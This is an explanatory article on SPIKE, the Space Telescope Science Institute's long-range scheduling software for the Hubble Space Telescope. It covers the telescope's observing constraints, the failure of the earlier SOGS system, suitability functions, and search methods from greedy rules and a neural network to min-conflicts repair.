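# SPIKE and the human review of Hubble Space Telescope observing schedules

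## Scheduling observations on Hubble

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope, a joint project with the European Space Agency, into low Earth orbit in April 1990. Astronomers anywhere in the world may apply to use it, and the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore decides, with the advice of outside reviewers, who will get time and when. For long-range scheduling the institute uses SPIKE, a program it began building in 1987, which allocates observations over a year or more. A second scheduling program, a control center and many people come between SPIKE's plan and the commands that Hubble carries out, and SPIKE has never commanded the telescope itself. The people check observing programs, correct the plan, build each week's schedule and inspect the result.

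Hubble's users have almost no freedom to change targets at short notice, unlike astronomers at a mountain telescope, who can switch when clouds come over. Hubble's onboard computers carry out stored commands, and staff on the ground must reserve contacts with relay satellites to send those commands and receive data. STScI therefore had to schedule nearly everything in detail beforehand, as Johnston explained in *Spike*, a progress report from late 1991. Observers could intervene in real time only to make small pointing corrections that put a target in the right part of an instrument.

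### Operating limits

Hubble orbits the Earth about once every 95 minutes. The Earth blocks its view of a target in the plane of the orbit for about 44 minutes of each orbit, according to STScI's *HST Primer*, a guide for people planning observations. Targets within 24° of the orbit's poles never pass behind the Earth, but Hubble cannot observe close to the Earth's edge, so the zone of continuous viewing is smaller than that. The zone moves because the plane of the orbit rotates once every 56 days.

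Hubble also loses observing time to the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region above South America and the South Atlantic where Earth's Van Allen radiation belts reach down to the telescope's altitude. Radiation there swamps the instruments and guidance sensors with false signal, so observing almost always stops for 20 to 25 minutes on each crossing. Hubble crosses the region on seven to nine orbits in a row, then has five or six clear orbits before the daily cycle repeats. Some detectors can work only in the clear orbits. Gainor (2020) recounts in *Not Yet Imagined*, a NASA history of Hubble's operations, that in the months after launch the radiation also altered the guidance sensors' memory, so controllers had to devise special procedures for the crossings.

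The telescope turns at about 6° a minute, the speed of a clock's minute hand, and then needs some 13 minutes more to correct its attitude and find its guide stars. Schedulers try to put long turns where they take up the least observing time, when the Earth blocks the target or the telescope is inside the Anomaly. STScI also now requires a target to be more than 62.5° from the Sun. In the 1990s the usual limit was 50°, and PBS listed others of 9° from the Moon and 15.5° from the sunlit part of the Earth. Over a year the Sun moves all the way around the sky, so the present limit rules out a target on its path for about four months.

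The date of an observation limits the telescope's roll, its rotation about its line of sight, because the solar arrays need sunlight and the thermal design assumes that the Sun always heats the same side. Each target has one best roll angle on any given date. STScI allows departures from it of less than about 5° when the telescope points within 90° of the Sun, and less than 30° at nearly all larger angles from the Sun. An astronomer who needs a camera at a particular angle on the sky can therefore observe only on certain dates. Before launch, Muscettola and Smith noted in their paper *State-Based Scheduling* that schedulers could sometimes relax a roll limit and accept less electricity. The telescope then had to spend long enough at a better angle to recharge its batteries, so whether one observation is possible can depend on the ones around it.

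Hubble's Fine Guidance Sensors hold the telescope still by locking onto guide stars. Typically, one sensor tracks a star to keep the pointing steady while a second tracks another to keep the roll steady. The sensors see only small patches of sky, so Hubble needed a catalog with a hundred stars per square degree, but before launch the best existing one had about six. Gainor reports that STScI spent eight years making a new catalog from 1,477 photographic plates and published it in 1989 with nearly 19 million objects. Even so, a target may lack suitable guide stars at a given roll angle. This has become a bigger problem since June 2024, when Hubble began operating in a mode that uses fewer gyroscopes and allows fewer orientations. In *Single Star Guiding*, Rafelski (2026) gives this as one reason many imaging observations will now use a single guide star by default and rely on a gyroscope to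 control the roll.

Planners also cannot predict Hubble's position exactly, especially far ahead, because the thin upper atmosphere slows it by an amount that varies with solar activity. A prediction made two days ahead can be wrong by 30 kilometers, and one made 44 days ahead by about 4,000 kilometers, which Hubble covers in roughly nine minutes. Planners can tell months in advance that a target will be far enough from the Sun in a given week, but not that the Earth will be out of the way at a particular minute. According to STScI's *Reduced Gyro Mode Tips and Resources*, observations tied to an exact time cannot go on the schedule more than about ten weeks ahead.

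### The size of the problem

Miller and Johnston, who worked on SPIKE at STScI, reported that around the time of launch a year's pool contained about 300 proposals, with tens of thousands of exposures on a few thousand targets. Johnston's own figure was 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year.

Each observation was subject to the operating limits above and often to conditions set by the astronomer. An astronomer following a variable star may want exposures at set intervals. Another may want a second exposure at least 90 days after the first, or one that depends on the first one's results. In *Planning and Scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope* (1994), Miller described constraints with timescales from minutes to years and observed that no single factor decided the schedule, so every choice involved trade-offs among several. Programs also changed after astronomers submitted them, so part of the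 work had to be redone.

A good schedule can raise the telescope's observing efficiency, roughly the share of time that goes to observing. According to Gainor, controllers at STScI and NASA raised it from 33 percent to 42 percent in 1993. By 1998 it was about 55 percent for a single instrument, partly because better scheduling reduced the time lost to turns and preparations.

### The failure of SOGS

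NASA's first answer to the scheduling problem was the Science Operations Ground System (SOGS). The agency gave the contract to the aerospace company TRW in 1981, the year STScI was founded. The core of SOGS was a FORTRAN program called the Science Planning and Scheduling System (SPSS). According to Muscettola and Smith's *Constraint-Based Integration of Planning and Scheduling for Space-Based Observatory Management*, SPSS was originally meant to take a year of observing programs and produce instructions that the spacecraft could execute, with as little human intervention as possible.

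It could not do this. M. Mitchell Waldrop explained why in a March 1989 article in *Science*, and *Bad news about Hubble Space Telescope* (Martin 1989) circulated extracts from it. NASA's specification called for an algorithm that would schedule the telescope minute by minute. The unstated assumption was that many thousands of these small schedules could be added up to make a schedule for a month or a year. But the number of combinations to consider grows faster than exponentially with the number of observations. Computer scientists call this a combinatorial explosion and had understood it for some forty years.

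Ten observations can be made in 3,628,800 different orders, twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and 10,000 in a number of orders with more than 35,000 digits. Most of these orders break some constraint, but a program that plans only at the level of minutes has to lay out turns, guide star acquisitions and passages behind the Earth to find out which. It also cannot schedule each month separately, because an exposure in January may fix the date of another in April. Much of the work would be wasted anyway, because a minute-by-minute timetable for next autumn depends on where the telescope will be in its orbit, which nobody can yet predict.

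The usual remedy is an algorithm that, in Waldrop's comparison, plans its trip with a road map. SOGS had no such algorithm. Its parts also depended on one another so closely that fixing one bug tended to create others elsewhere, and installing a new release meant shutting down the whole system for days. Astronomers at STScI found that it could not track planets adequately. The cost rose from $30 million in the original contract to about $70 million, and the code reached about a million lines, roughly ten times the first estimate. In March 1989, three years after its supposed completion, SOGS still ran at a third of its best speed, and dozens of programmers were still working on it.

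The delay did less harm than it might have because NASA postponed Hubble's launch from October 1986 to 1990 after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. STScI conceded in a 1987 report, quoted by Gainor, that operations beginning on the original date would have suffered "a great many restrictions" because of the ground system. During the postponement, a team under the STScI astronomer Rodger Doxsey worked with NASA and the contractors to make SOGS usable.

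Waldrop laid much of the blame on the aerospace industry's habit of building software to a fixed list of requirements instead of trying out prototypes. That may be right about the bugs and the tangled code, but it explains less about the scheduler, because the requirement itself was flawed. Even a program that met NASA's specification perfectly would have had no practical way to plan a year of observations.

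### Long-range and weekly scheduling

STScI kept SPSS and modified it extensively, but used SPIKE instead to schedule the year as a whole. SPIKE originally assigned each observation to a particular week, and SPSS then scheduled one week at a time in detail. Goddard Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Maryland that controls Hubble, sent the commands to the telescope.

The division works because the two stages need different information. Over a year, what counts is whether the Sun is far enough away, whether the roll angle is possible, whether linked observations keep their distance and whether a week has room left. SPIKE combines considerations of this kind into a score for each possible time, its suitability function. It can leave out the turns and instrument warm-ups, which matter only once the neighboring observations are known. It also handles fewer objects, since it places scheduling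 units, groups of exposures that Hubble executes together, and these contained about five exposures each on average. (Later documents call them visits.)

The long-range problem is still enormous. Grouping 10,000 exposures five to a unit gives 2,000 units, and the number of ways to distribute them over 52 weeks has more than 3,400 digits. But a program can evaluate each assignment with little computation, because it does not need to build a timetable first.

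The drawback is that the long-range plan can put an observation in the wrong week. Miller acknowledged that weekly scheduling, which had more information to work with, sometimes revealed problems that long-range planning had missed. The observation would then drop out of its week and leave a gap that somebody had to fill. Partly for this reason, STScI later began giving each visit a plan window, usually several weeks long, in which it commits to trying to schedule the visit.

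The planning, scheduling and command software has remained separate. A diagram of the ground system from September 2002, reproduced in a Goddard Space Flight Center (2004) presentation, shows SPIKE under science planning, SPSS under science scheduling and a third element for command management. The software was divided this way even though Hubble's flight controllers worked in the same STScI building as the planners from 2000 to 2006.

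### From proposal to execution

Suppose an astronomer wants two spectra of a variable star, taken at least 90 days apart. Panels of outside astronomers review the proposal, and the director of STScI makes the final choice. *Managing Hubble Science* (Berger, 2007) reported 821 proposals, of which about one in seven would succeed. If the proposal is selected, the astronomer writes a detailed observing program that gives the target, exposures, instrument settings and 90-day condition.

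At STScI, a Program Coordinator works with the observing team to make the program schedulable. In the early 1990s, software called Transformation grouped the exposures into scheduling units, and staff then used SPIKE to check when each unit could run. If a unit could never or hardly ever run, they changed the program, perhaps by loosening a condition or choosing another way to carry out the observation. SPIKE can explain why an observation does not fit, but a person has to decide which condition the science can do without.

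A planner in the long-range planning group then uses SPIKE to schedule the units of all the programs together. The planner can let the software search for a plan or assign a unit to a week by hand. For the variable star, if the first spectrum is scheduled for March, the second cannot be taken until June.

In the procedure that Miller and Johnston described in 1991, the list of units for a given week passed to SPSS some months before execution. There, a person called a calendar builder assembles the detailed schedule for the week. In the early years, what Muscettola and Smith called "a sizable group of operations astronomers" did this work by placing observations on the timeline interactively, although NASA had ordered an automatic system. By 2007, building Hubble's schedule as a whole was a full-time job for 15 people, according to Berger. The weekly schedule finally gives the March spectrum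 a start time, a roll angle, the turn toward the star, guide stars and contacts with relay satellites.

In the first years, staff at Goddard translated that schedule into the detailed instructions that make up the command loads. STScI later took over the translation, but the Flight Operations Team issues the commands. Since June 2011 an automated system has handled the routine transmissions, with controllers regularly in the room only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays. The system phones them if something goes wrong. A mistake in a schedule can therefore reach the telescope when nobody is at a console, so most of the responsibility for catching it falls on the people who handle the observation earlier.

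SPSS sends back to SPIKE the start time and roll angle of each unit it scheduled for the week, along with a list of the units it did not schedule. After Hubble makes its observations, the data-processing system supplies a definitive list of what the telescope executed. SPIKE compares that list with the schedule and reports any differences to the planner, who may have to reschedule an observation for another week.

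## How SPIKE represents constraints and preferences

A planner moving an observation needs to know which weeks are possible and which of those are good. SPIKE records both in the suitability function, which gives a number for each candidate start time. Zero means the observation cannot start then, one is the nominal value, and anything in between means it may start then but another time would be better. Johnston and Hans-Martin Adorf called the idea novel in *Scheduling with neural networks*, where they used it for both strict and "soft" relationships between observations.

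SPIKE stores the function as a series of steps. In *Genetic Algorithms Applied to the Scheduling of The Hubble Space Telescope*, Sponsler, one of SPIKE's developers, gave the example of a function that is 0 until time 100, 0.5 from 100 to 150, 1 from 150 to 200, 0.5 from 200 to 300, and 0 after that. Multiplying two step functions gives another step function, so SPIKE can combine constraints step by step without examining every minute of the year.

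### Combining constraints

Several constraints usually bear on the same observation, and SPIKE multiplies their suitabilities:

S(t) = s₁(t) × s₂(t) × … × sₙ(t)

Here t is a possible start time, and each s is the suitability one constraint gives it. Miller, Johnston and three colleagues illustrated the rule with two constraints in NASA's *1988 Goddard Conference on Space Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (1988). Sun avoidance is strict, so its function drops to zero whenever the target is too near the Sun. The guide star constraint is a preference, since three independent pairs are better than one, but one is enough.

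Suppose that at some time the Sun constraint has the value 1, guide stars 0.8 and roll 0.5. The product is 0.4, a poor but possible time. If the Sun constraint is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other two are. An average would not rule that time out. Values of 0 for the Sun, 0.8 for guide stars and 1 for roll average 0.6, which looks acceptable even though the telescope would be pointing too close to the Sun.

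In *Automated Observation Scheduling for the VLT*, a paper on using SPIKE's methods for a large planned European telescope, Johnston (1988) gave two reasons for multiplying the factors. Multiplication matches the intuitive way of combining evidence for and against a time. Johnston also held that it follows logically if the combination is associative, so that grouping the factors differently doesn't change the result, and monotonic, so that improving a factor doesn't make the result worse.

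The logical argument requires stronger conditions than these. Taking the lowest factor as the result is also associative, and raising a factor never lowers that result. Ruling this out requires a condition that raising any factor always raises the result, unless another factor is zero. Even then, and assuming that the rule for combining factors has no sudden jumps, the conditions guarantee only that the factors multiply on some scale. They do not determine whether a single pair of guide stars should get 0.8 or 0.6 on that scale.

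The rule for combining scores affects which week ranks higher. SPIKE multiplies them, so a week with three small drawbacks, each scored at 0.8, gets 0.51 and ranks below a week with one drawback scored at 0.6. If SPIKE took the lowest score instead, the week with three small drawbacks would rank higher.

A scheduling unit may contain several exposures, each with its own suitability. In the 1988 design, the unit's suitability was the geometric mean of these values (the square root of the product for two exposures, the cube root for three, and so on). Two exposures with suitabilities of 1 and 0.25 give the unit 0.5, and a single zero rules out the whole unit. A plain product would have given large units low scores just because they contained more exposures. Miller and Johnston reported that when planning many programs together, SPIKE discarded the details of the exposures and treated each unit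 as a single activity.

### Links between observations

Sun avoidance, guide star availability and telescope roll restrict an observation regardless of when other observations occur. SPIKE's designers called these absolute constraints, and their effect is fixed before planning begins. A relative constraint depends on the timing of another observation. If B must start at least 90 days after A, the times open to B change once A is scheduled.

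The link narrows the choice even before that. Suppose A can start between day 10 and day 60, and B between day 50 and day 120. B cannot start before day 100, 90 days after A's earliest possible start. Since B must start by day 120, A must start by day 30.

The NASA conference paper describes how SPIKE reaches such results. The program starts from the absolute suitabilities of A and B. From the times open to A, it calculates a temporary function for B, then multiplies this by B's absolute suitability to get B's new suitability. It uses B's new suitability to revise A's in the same way, and alternates between the two until neither changes. This procedure, known as constraint propagation, does not depend on the kind of constraint involved, so programmers could add new kinds without rewriting it. It also saves work by considering only observations linked to one another, directly or through others.

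A commitment starts the same process. When a planner commits A to a week, SPIKE sets A's suitability to zero everywhere outside that week and keeps any zeros inside it. Propagation then removes every time for B that is less than 90 days after A's earliest remaining start.

Links can also form chains. If B must start 30 to 40 days after A, and C must start 60 to 80 days after B, then C must start 90 to 120 days after A, even though the astronomer never specified this. SPIKE derives the constraint between A and C and stores it like any other, so a commitment for A changes C directly. Miller and Johnston found that the scheduler's improved performance was well worth the extra computation and memory. According to Johnston, the Transformation software used SPIKE's routines to derive these constraints when it formed the scheduling units and saved them in files with the units, so they did not have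 to be derived again for each plan.

### Weeks and their limits

For long-range planning, SPIKE divides a period of several years into segments, normally one week long. The software doesn't require one-week segments. In the 1988 design, a segment only had to be longer than a day, and segments could differ in length or have gaps between them. At the time, the team had in mind a coarse plan with segments of about two months, roughly the time Hubble's orbital plane takes to complete a rotation. Planners would later divide these segments into weeks.

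A commitment requires a unit to start within its segment, but the unit may finish in the next one. The commitment does not set the order of the units within a week.

Each segment also has limits on the total exposure time, data volume, relay satellite contacts and real-time interaction that its units may use. A nearly full week may have room only for a short unit. Sponsler and Johnston explained in *An Approach To Rescheduling Activities Based On Determination of Priority and Disruptivity* that SPIKE also represents each resource as a suitability function, with values that fall as units use up the resource. Scientifically unrelated observations can therefore affect each other's scheduling. For example, a long exposure of a galaxy can push somebody else's comet observation into another week.

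STScI deliberately set these limits above a week's capacity. Miller and Johnston gave a target of about 20 percent above capacity, and Sponsler and Johnston gave 30 percent. The surplus came from "supplemental" programs, which STScI had accepted without guaranteeing that they would run. A week that satisfied SPIKE's resource limits could therefore contain more observations than the telescope had time to make.

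### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An astronomer wants two observations, A and B, of the same star, and B must start at least two weeks after A. The plan covers five weeks. The star is too close to the Sun to observe in week 5. The spacecraft's roll angle is best in week 3, so the other weeks have lower roll scores. Both observations have the same Sun and roll scores, and the timing link between them either allows or forbids a week.

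| Week | Sun | Roll | Sun × roll | A, with link | B, with link | A, once committed to week 2 | B, after that commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cannot start before week 1, so B cannot start before week 3. Because of the Sun, B cannot start after week 4, so A cannot start after week 2. Another round of propagation changes nothing. Propagation has ruled out week 3 for A, which has the best roll angle, before anybody has made a decision.

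The planner now commits A to week 2, the better of its two remaining weeks. SPIKE sets A's suitability in week 1 to zero. The earliest week for B moves from week 3 to week 4, and B's best available score falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

Resource limits could change the choice. If other programs fill week 4 before the planner commits A, B can run only in week 3. A then has to go into week 1, despite its score of 0.4. If week 4 fills up after the planner has committed A to week 2, B has no week left, and somebody has to move A or make room for B.

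### Scoring a whole plan

SPIKE measures how well a plan meets the preferences by its summed suitability. The program takes each unit's highest suitability among the weeks still open to that unit, then adds these values across all units. In the example, the sum before any commitment is 0.7 for A plus 1.0 for B, or 1.7.

No plan reaches 1.7, because A's best week is week 2, B's is week 3, and the two observations must be at least two weeks apart. The three possible plans give totals of 1.4 (weeks 1 and 3), 1.2 (weeks 1 and 4) and 1.5 (weeks 2 and 4). The sum before commitments is an upper limit because it counts each unit's best week, whether or not the units can have those weeks together. Each commitment can close weeks to other units but cannot open any, so the total can only fall or stay the same.

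The order of the commitments can also affect the total suitability. Sponsler constructed a case with three observations, A, B and C, no two of which could be more than two time units apart. Suitabilities in this case could exceed 1. Committing A to time 1 and B to time 3 ruled out C at time 5 and gave a total suitability of 20. Committing C and B first ruled out A instead and gave a total of 15.

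Summed suitability alone can be a poor measure of a schedule's quality. Ten observations at 0.5 have the same sum as five at 1, although the schedule with ten fulfills twice as many requests. When Sponsler tested an experimental search method, he rated schedules by multiplying the summed suitability by e^(10f), where f was the fraction of observations placed. If two schedules had equal sums, one that placed 90 percent of the observations got 37 percent of the rating of one that placed them all. Johnston also listed the number of observations and the total observing time as measures of quality, alongside the summed preferences.

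The team also reported in the NASA paper that the sum did not reflect a week filling up until some unit could no longer be placed in any week. An automatic search that relied on the sum could therefore produce poor schedules before their sums differed from those of better ones. The definition omits priority, so moving an important observation from a week scored at 1 to one scored at 0.5 changes the sum by the same amount as making the same move with a supplemental one.

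### Judgments as numbers

The positions of the Sun and the star determine when the Sun constraint is zero, but no measurement can show that a roll angle should have a suitability of 0.7. The NASA paper acknowledged that people had to use their judgment to set the shapes and scales of the suitability functions, and that the relative importance of different constraints still needed substantial investigation.

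Very different problems can have the same score. A poor roll angle may reduce the electricity from the solar arrays. Having only one pair of guide stars leaves no spare if one of them turns out to be a double star, which Hubble's sensors cannot track. If both problems have a score of 0.5, SPIKE treats them as equally bad, and the product of the scores does not show which problem lowered it. A planner can find out by displaying the constraints separately, but an automatic search compares only the products.

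Johnston defended such numbers by describing scheduling software as a support tool for the people who make the decisions. Its criteria "basically represent human decision rules and value judgements", so users had to be able to see every aspect of the problem and override any of the software's choices. Strict constraints could not replace these judgments, because they eliminate impossible schedules but do not settle whether to favor a high-priority observation or one that better suits the conditions. In 1990, Johnston presented SPIKE as a set of techniques for problems in which preferences conflict and uncertainty matters, and in 1994 Miller still counted the ability to express value judgments among its important features.

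This is a convincing case for using numbers, since planners would otherwise have to make the same trade-offs less openly, but it gives much less support to any particular number. Neither the 1988 conference paper nor Miller and Johnston's 1991 paper compares SPIKE's scores with how astronomers would rank the weeks. The difference between 0.3 and 0.9 probably matters to an observer, but the papers give no reason to put much weight on the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

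### Weekly averages

SPIKE also relies on averages when planning far ahead. According to the NASA paper, Hubble's position in its orbit could be predicted accurately only about three months in advance. That pre-launch estimate seems optimistic given the errors STScI now expects after six weeks. But analysts could forecast the orientation of the orbital plane with reasonable accuracy about a year ahead, and that orientation determines how much of each day a target is visible while Hubble is outside the South Atlantic Anomaly. SPIKE could therefore estimate the number and length of observing opportunities on a day many months away without knowing exactly when each would begin.

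According to Sponsler and Johnston, the availability of relay satellites needed the same statistical treatment. The designers would have used averages for some constraints even if they could have predicted the orbit perfectly, because averages reduced the computation and were accurate enough for choosing a week.

Weekly averages are less useful for judging what will happen within the week. An average suitability of 0.5 may describe a week that is mediocre throughout, or excellent for three and a half days and forbidden for the rest. SPIKE keeps the underlying function, including the forbidden days, but the automatic strategies that Miller and Johnston described used the averages to choose between weeks. Two units that can each run only on the same Tuesday may both look suitable for that week, and their combined exposure time may be within the week's limit, even though the telescope cannot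 observe both targets at once.

Links between observations can cause the same kind of trouble. In the worked example, placing A in week 2 and B in week 4 satisfies the two-week separation only if B runs at least as late in its week as A does in week 2. If A runs on the Friday of week 2 and B on the Monday of week 4, they are only ten days apart. Coordinating linked exposures in different weeks was already laborious before SPIKE went into operation. In 1988, staff using SPSS had to do it largely by hand.

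## How SPIKE searches for a plan

Once SPIKE has calculated a suitability for every scheduling unit in every week, a planner or a computer program has to choose the weeks. For Hubble's first observing programs, planners mostly did this by hand, displaying one program at a time and picking weeks with high suitability (Miller and Johnston, 1991). Choosing by hand is impractical when thousands of units compete for the same weeks, so STScI developed automatic search methods.

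A small invented problem shows how these methods differ. Four units must each be assigned to one of three weeks, and each week has room for 10 hours of exposure and 10 gigabits of data. The last three columns give each week's suitability for each unit.

| Unit | Exposure (hours) | Data (gigabits) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
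| C | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

A takes too long to share a week with B or D, and C produces too much data to share a week with either. A and C fit together exactly, as do B and D.

### Greedy strategies

SPIKE's simplest strategies built a plan one unit at a time. The program picked a unit and a week by a fixed rule, assigned the unit to that week, worked out the effects on the other units, and repeated this until it could place no more. Computer scientists call such a method greedy because each step chooses what is best for one unit without considering the consequences for the rest.

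One rule chose the unit and week with the highest average suitability, taking the first it found if several were equal. Another chose the unit with the least time open to it. A third chose the unit with the most links to others and used open time only to break ties. Planners could restrict any of these rules to a chosen set of units, such as the high-priority ones, so that SPIKE assigned weeks to those units first.

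The strategies were fast, but Miller and Johnston acknowledged that they could produce very poor plans, with many units left unscheduled or assigned to bad weeks. In the example, the highest suitability in the table is 0.9. The program finds it first for A in week 1 and puts A there. It then puts C in week 2, also at 0.9. B can no longer be scheduled, because A has used too much of the exposure time in week 1 and C too much of the data allowance in week 2. D goes into week 3. The resulting plan has three units, although a plan with all four is possible.

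Starting with the most constrained unit does not help here because all four units have two weeks open. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, it puts A in week 1, B in week 2 and C in week 3, and this time leaves out D.

A program can recover from such a mistake by backtracking, which means undoing the latest choice and trying another. This takes an instant with four units. In a large problem, the mistake may lie hundreds of choices back, and the program may try a vast number of later combinations before it gets back to it.

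### The neural network

Johnston and Adorf, who worked at the European coordinating facility for Hubble near Munich, instead adapted a kind of neural network that the physicist John Hopfield had described in 1982. In SPIKE's version, the network is a grid with a row for each scheduling unit and a column for each week. Each cell holds a neuron that is either on (1) or off (0). If the neuron in row B and column 2 is on, the plan has unit B in week 2.

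Each neuron receives an input that depends on the state of the others. Johnston and Adorf, in *Learning in Stochastic Neural Networks for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, gave it as

x(i, j) = b(i, j) + Σ W(i, j; m, n) × y(m, n)

Here x(i, j) is the input to the neuron for unit i in week j, and b(i, j) is a fixed amount for that neuron. The sum runs over all the neurons in the grid. Each y is 1 or 0, and each W is the strength of the connection between two neurons. In SPIKE, a neuron should be on if its input is positive and off otherwise.

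These inputs add up, whereas SPIKE multiplies suitabilities. The designers therefore used logarithms, which turn products into sums. For example, 0.8 times 0.5 is 0.4, and the natural logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5, −0.22 and −0.69, add up to that of 0.4, about −0.92. A forbidden week has a suitability of zero, which has no logarithm, so it gets a negative weight too large for any positive input to overcome. The connections between linked units work the same way. If putting A in week 2 makes week 3 impossible for B, the neuron for A in week 2 strongly inhibits the neuron for B in week 3. When a week fills up, that week's neurons for units that no longer fit also receive a large negative input.

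To run the network, the program picks a row at random and finds the neuron in it whose state is most inconsistent with its input. It switches that neuron on or off, then picks another row. The search ends when every neuron's state is consistent with its input, or when the program reaches its step limit.

In a standard Hopfield network, the connections are symmetrical, meaning that any two neurons influence each other equally. The whole network can therefore be given an "energy" that falls with each change, so it can never return to an earlier state and must eventually settle. But it may settle on a useless plan. Even an entirely empty plan is stable, because the logarithm of a suitability of 1 or less is never positive.

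Johnston and Adorf solved this by adding a guard neuron to each row. When a unit has no assigned week, its guard turns on and sends every neuron in the row a positive input large enough to overcome conflicts with other units. Once the unit has a week, the guard keeps the row's other neurons off. The network therefore cannot settle while a unit has no assigned week.

The guards also remove the guarantee that the network will settle. An active guard pushes the neurons in its row on, but an active neuron in the row pushes the guard off. The energy argument requires symmetrical connections, so it no longer applies. Suppose two units can run only in the same week, which has room for just one. The first unit's guard forces it into the week, and the conflict drives the second unit out. The second unit's guard then forces it back in, which drives the first out, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.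 In such cases, SPIKE could only stop after a set number of steps and start again.

Unlike most neural networks, SPIKE's did not need training, in which a program adjusts the connections until the network gives good answers to examples. Its connections could be calculated from the suitabilities alone. Johnston and Adorf devised an optional learning step that inferred extra constraints from trial runs. On random test problems with 30 variables, the network made a median of about 115 changes before settling without this training, and about 45 after three training runs. They did not test the step on Hubble schedules. It might have helped less there because SPIKE already derived the indirect links between observations before the search began.

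Johnston and Adorf's network solved the n-queens problem for 1,024 queens in less than 12 minutes. In this standard puzzle, n queens must be placed on an n × n chessboard so that none can attack another. The backtracking methods in an earlier study could not solve it for 97 queens in a reasonable time.

### Why the network worked

Steven Minton and two others at NASA's Ames Research Center joined Johnston to find out why the network was so effective. *Solving Large-Scale Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems Using a Heuristic Repair Method* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1990) presented a much simpler method and a theory of when it would work. *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account and describes how they tested two explanations.

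The team first suspected that the network benefited from searching at random. Backtracking explores possibilities in a fixed order and can spend a long time in a region that contains no solutions. They therefore tried a program that built random arrangements of queens from scratch until one worked. It performed better than simple backtracking but much worse than the network.

Their second explanation was that the network had more information. A program that builds a plan piece by piece can check a new choice only against the units it has already placed. If every unit already has a week, even a bad one, a program can count how many conflicts each move would leave. The network used this information when it changed the neuron most inconsistent with its input. Minton and colleagues reduced the idea to a rule they called min-conflicts, in which the program picks a variable in conflict and gives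 it the value that leaves the fewest conflicts.

A short program using this rule did even better than the network on the queens problem. The researchers ran it and several backtracking programs 100 times each on boards of increasing size. With 1,000 queens, ordinary backtracking found a solution in 13 percent of runs within the limit on moves, and a version that placed the most constrained queen first did so in 81 percent. The min-conflicts program never failed with 100 queens or more. It needed about 50 repairs whether there were 100 queens or a million, and it solved the million-queen problem in under four minutes.

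Much of this advantage came from the starting position. The program first placed each queen where it conflicted with the fewest earlier ones, which left an average of 13 queens in conflict on the million-queen board. When the program started from a random arrangement instead, the number of repairs grew in proportion to the size of the board. When the researchers gave the network the same start as the new program, it performed about as well.

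The method did badly on another standard problem, coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. When each point had about four neighbors, the chance of success within a fixed number of repairs fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew, and a well-known backtracking method did much better. Two large regions could each have a valid coloring that conflicted with the other's. Only a few conflicts then remained, along the boundary, but removing them meant recoloring one whole region, and no single repair indicated which direction to take.

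A simple model explains both results. Suppose that there is only one solution, each variable has k possible values, and constraints connect it to c others. A wrong value conflicts with each of those others with probability p, and d variables still have wrong values. Minton and colleagues showed that when d is less than pc, the probability that the rule chooses a wrong value is at most

(k − 1) × e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

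With 52 possible weeks, 40 connections and p = 0.5, this limit is below 0.1 percent when five units are in the wrong week. When 15 units are in the wrong week, the limit is above 100 percent and therefore provides no guarantee. The rule works best when each variable has many constraints and the starting plan is close to a solution.

Hubble's problem is more complicated than this model, since a limit on exposure time can involve all the units in a week at once. But Minton and colleagues thought the problem well suited to the method because few of its constraints were critical. A constraint is critical if fixing a violation of it means revising most of the plan. Their example was a student's four-year timetable in which a first-year course turns out not to be on offer. If the later courses all depend on it, the timetable has only one fault but needs rebuilding. SPIKE reduces this danger by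 deriving indirect links between observations. If one observation must come before a chain of others, putting it too late conflicts with every observation in the chain, and a program that counts conflicts is less likely to accept that placement.

### Repairing a flawed plan

SPIKE adopted the rule and dropped the network. By late 1991, its search had the following steps, as Johnston described them:

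```
repeat for many runs:

    INITIAL GUESS
    while any unit has no week:
        for each such unit, count the conflicts in every permitted week
        choose the unit with the fewest weeks tied for its lowest count
        put it in whichever of those weeks has the highest suitability

    REPAIR
    until no conflicts remain or the effort limit is reached:
        choose the unit with the most conflicts in its present week
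        move it to the week where it has the fewest conflicts

    REMOVAL
    while any conflicts remain:
        remove a conflicting unit, judged by low priority,
        many conflicts and low suitability

    FILLING GAPS
    go through the units without a week, best first,
        and place any that now fit without conflict

keep the best plan from all the runs
```

In the four-unit example, the initial guess starts the same way as the second greedy strategy. If ties are broken alphabetically, A goes into week 1, B into week 2 and C into week 3. D would conflict with A in week 1 and with C in week 3. The greedy strategy left D out, but the new method puts it in week 3 despite the conflict, because its suitability is higher there.

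C and D now have one conflict each, and the program takes C first. C would have one conflict in either of its weeks, with B in week 2 or D in week 3, so the program moves it to week 2, where its suitability is higher. B would also have one conflict in either of its weeks, with A in week 1 or C in week 2, and the program moves it to week 1, where its suitability is 0.8. A can share week 2 with C, so the program moves A there, which removes the last conflict.

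The finished plan has B in week 1, A and C in week 2, and D in week 3, with a total suitability of 3.3. The first two moves shifted the conflict between units without reducing the number of conflicts, until it reached a unit that could move to another week without causing a new one.

If A could run only in week 1, no plan could include all four units. The same moves would leave A and B in week 1, C in week 2 and D in week 3. If the search reached its effort limit at that point, SPIKE would remove A or B. If the two had the same priority, it would remove B, because each has one conflict and B has the lower suitability. B would not fit into week 2 with C either, so it would stay off the plan.

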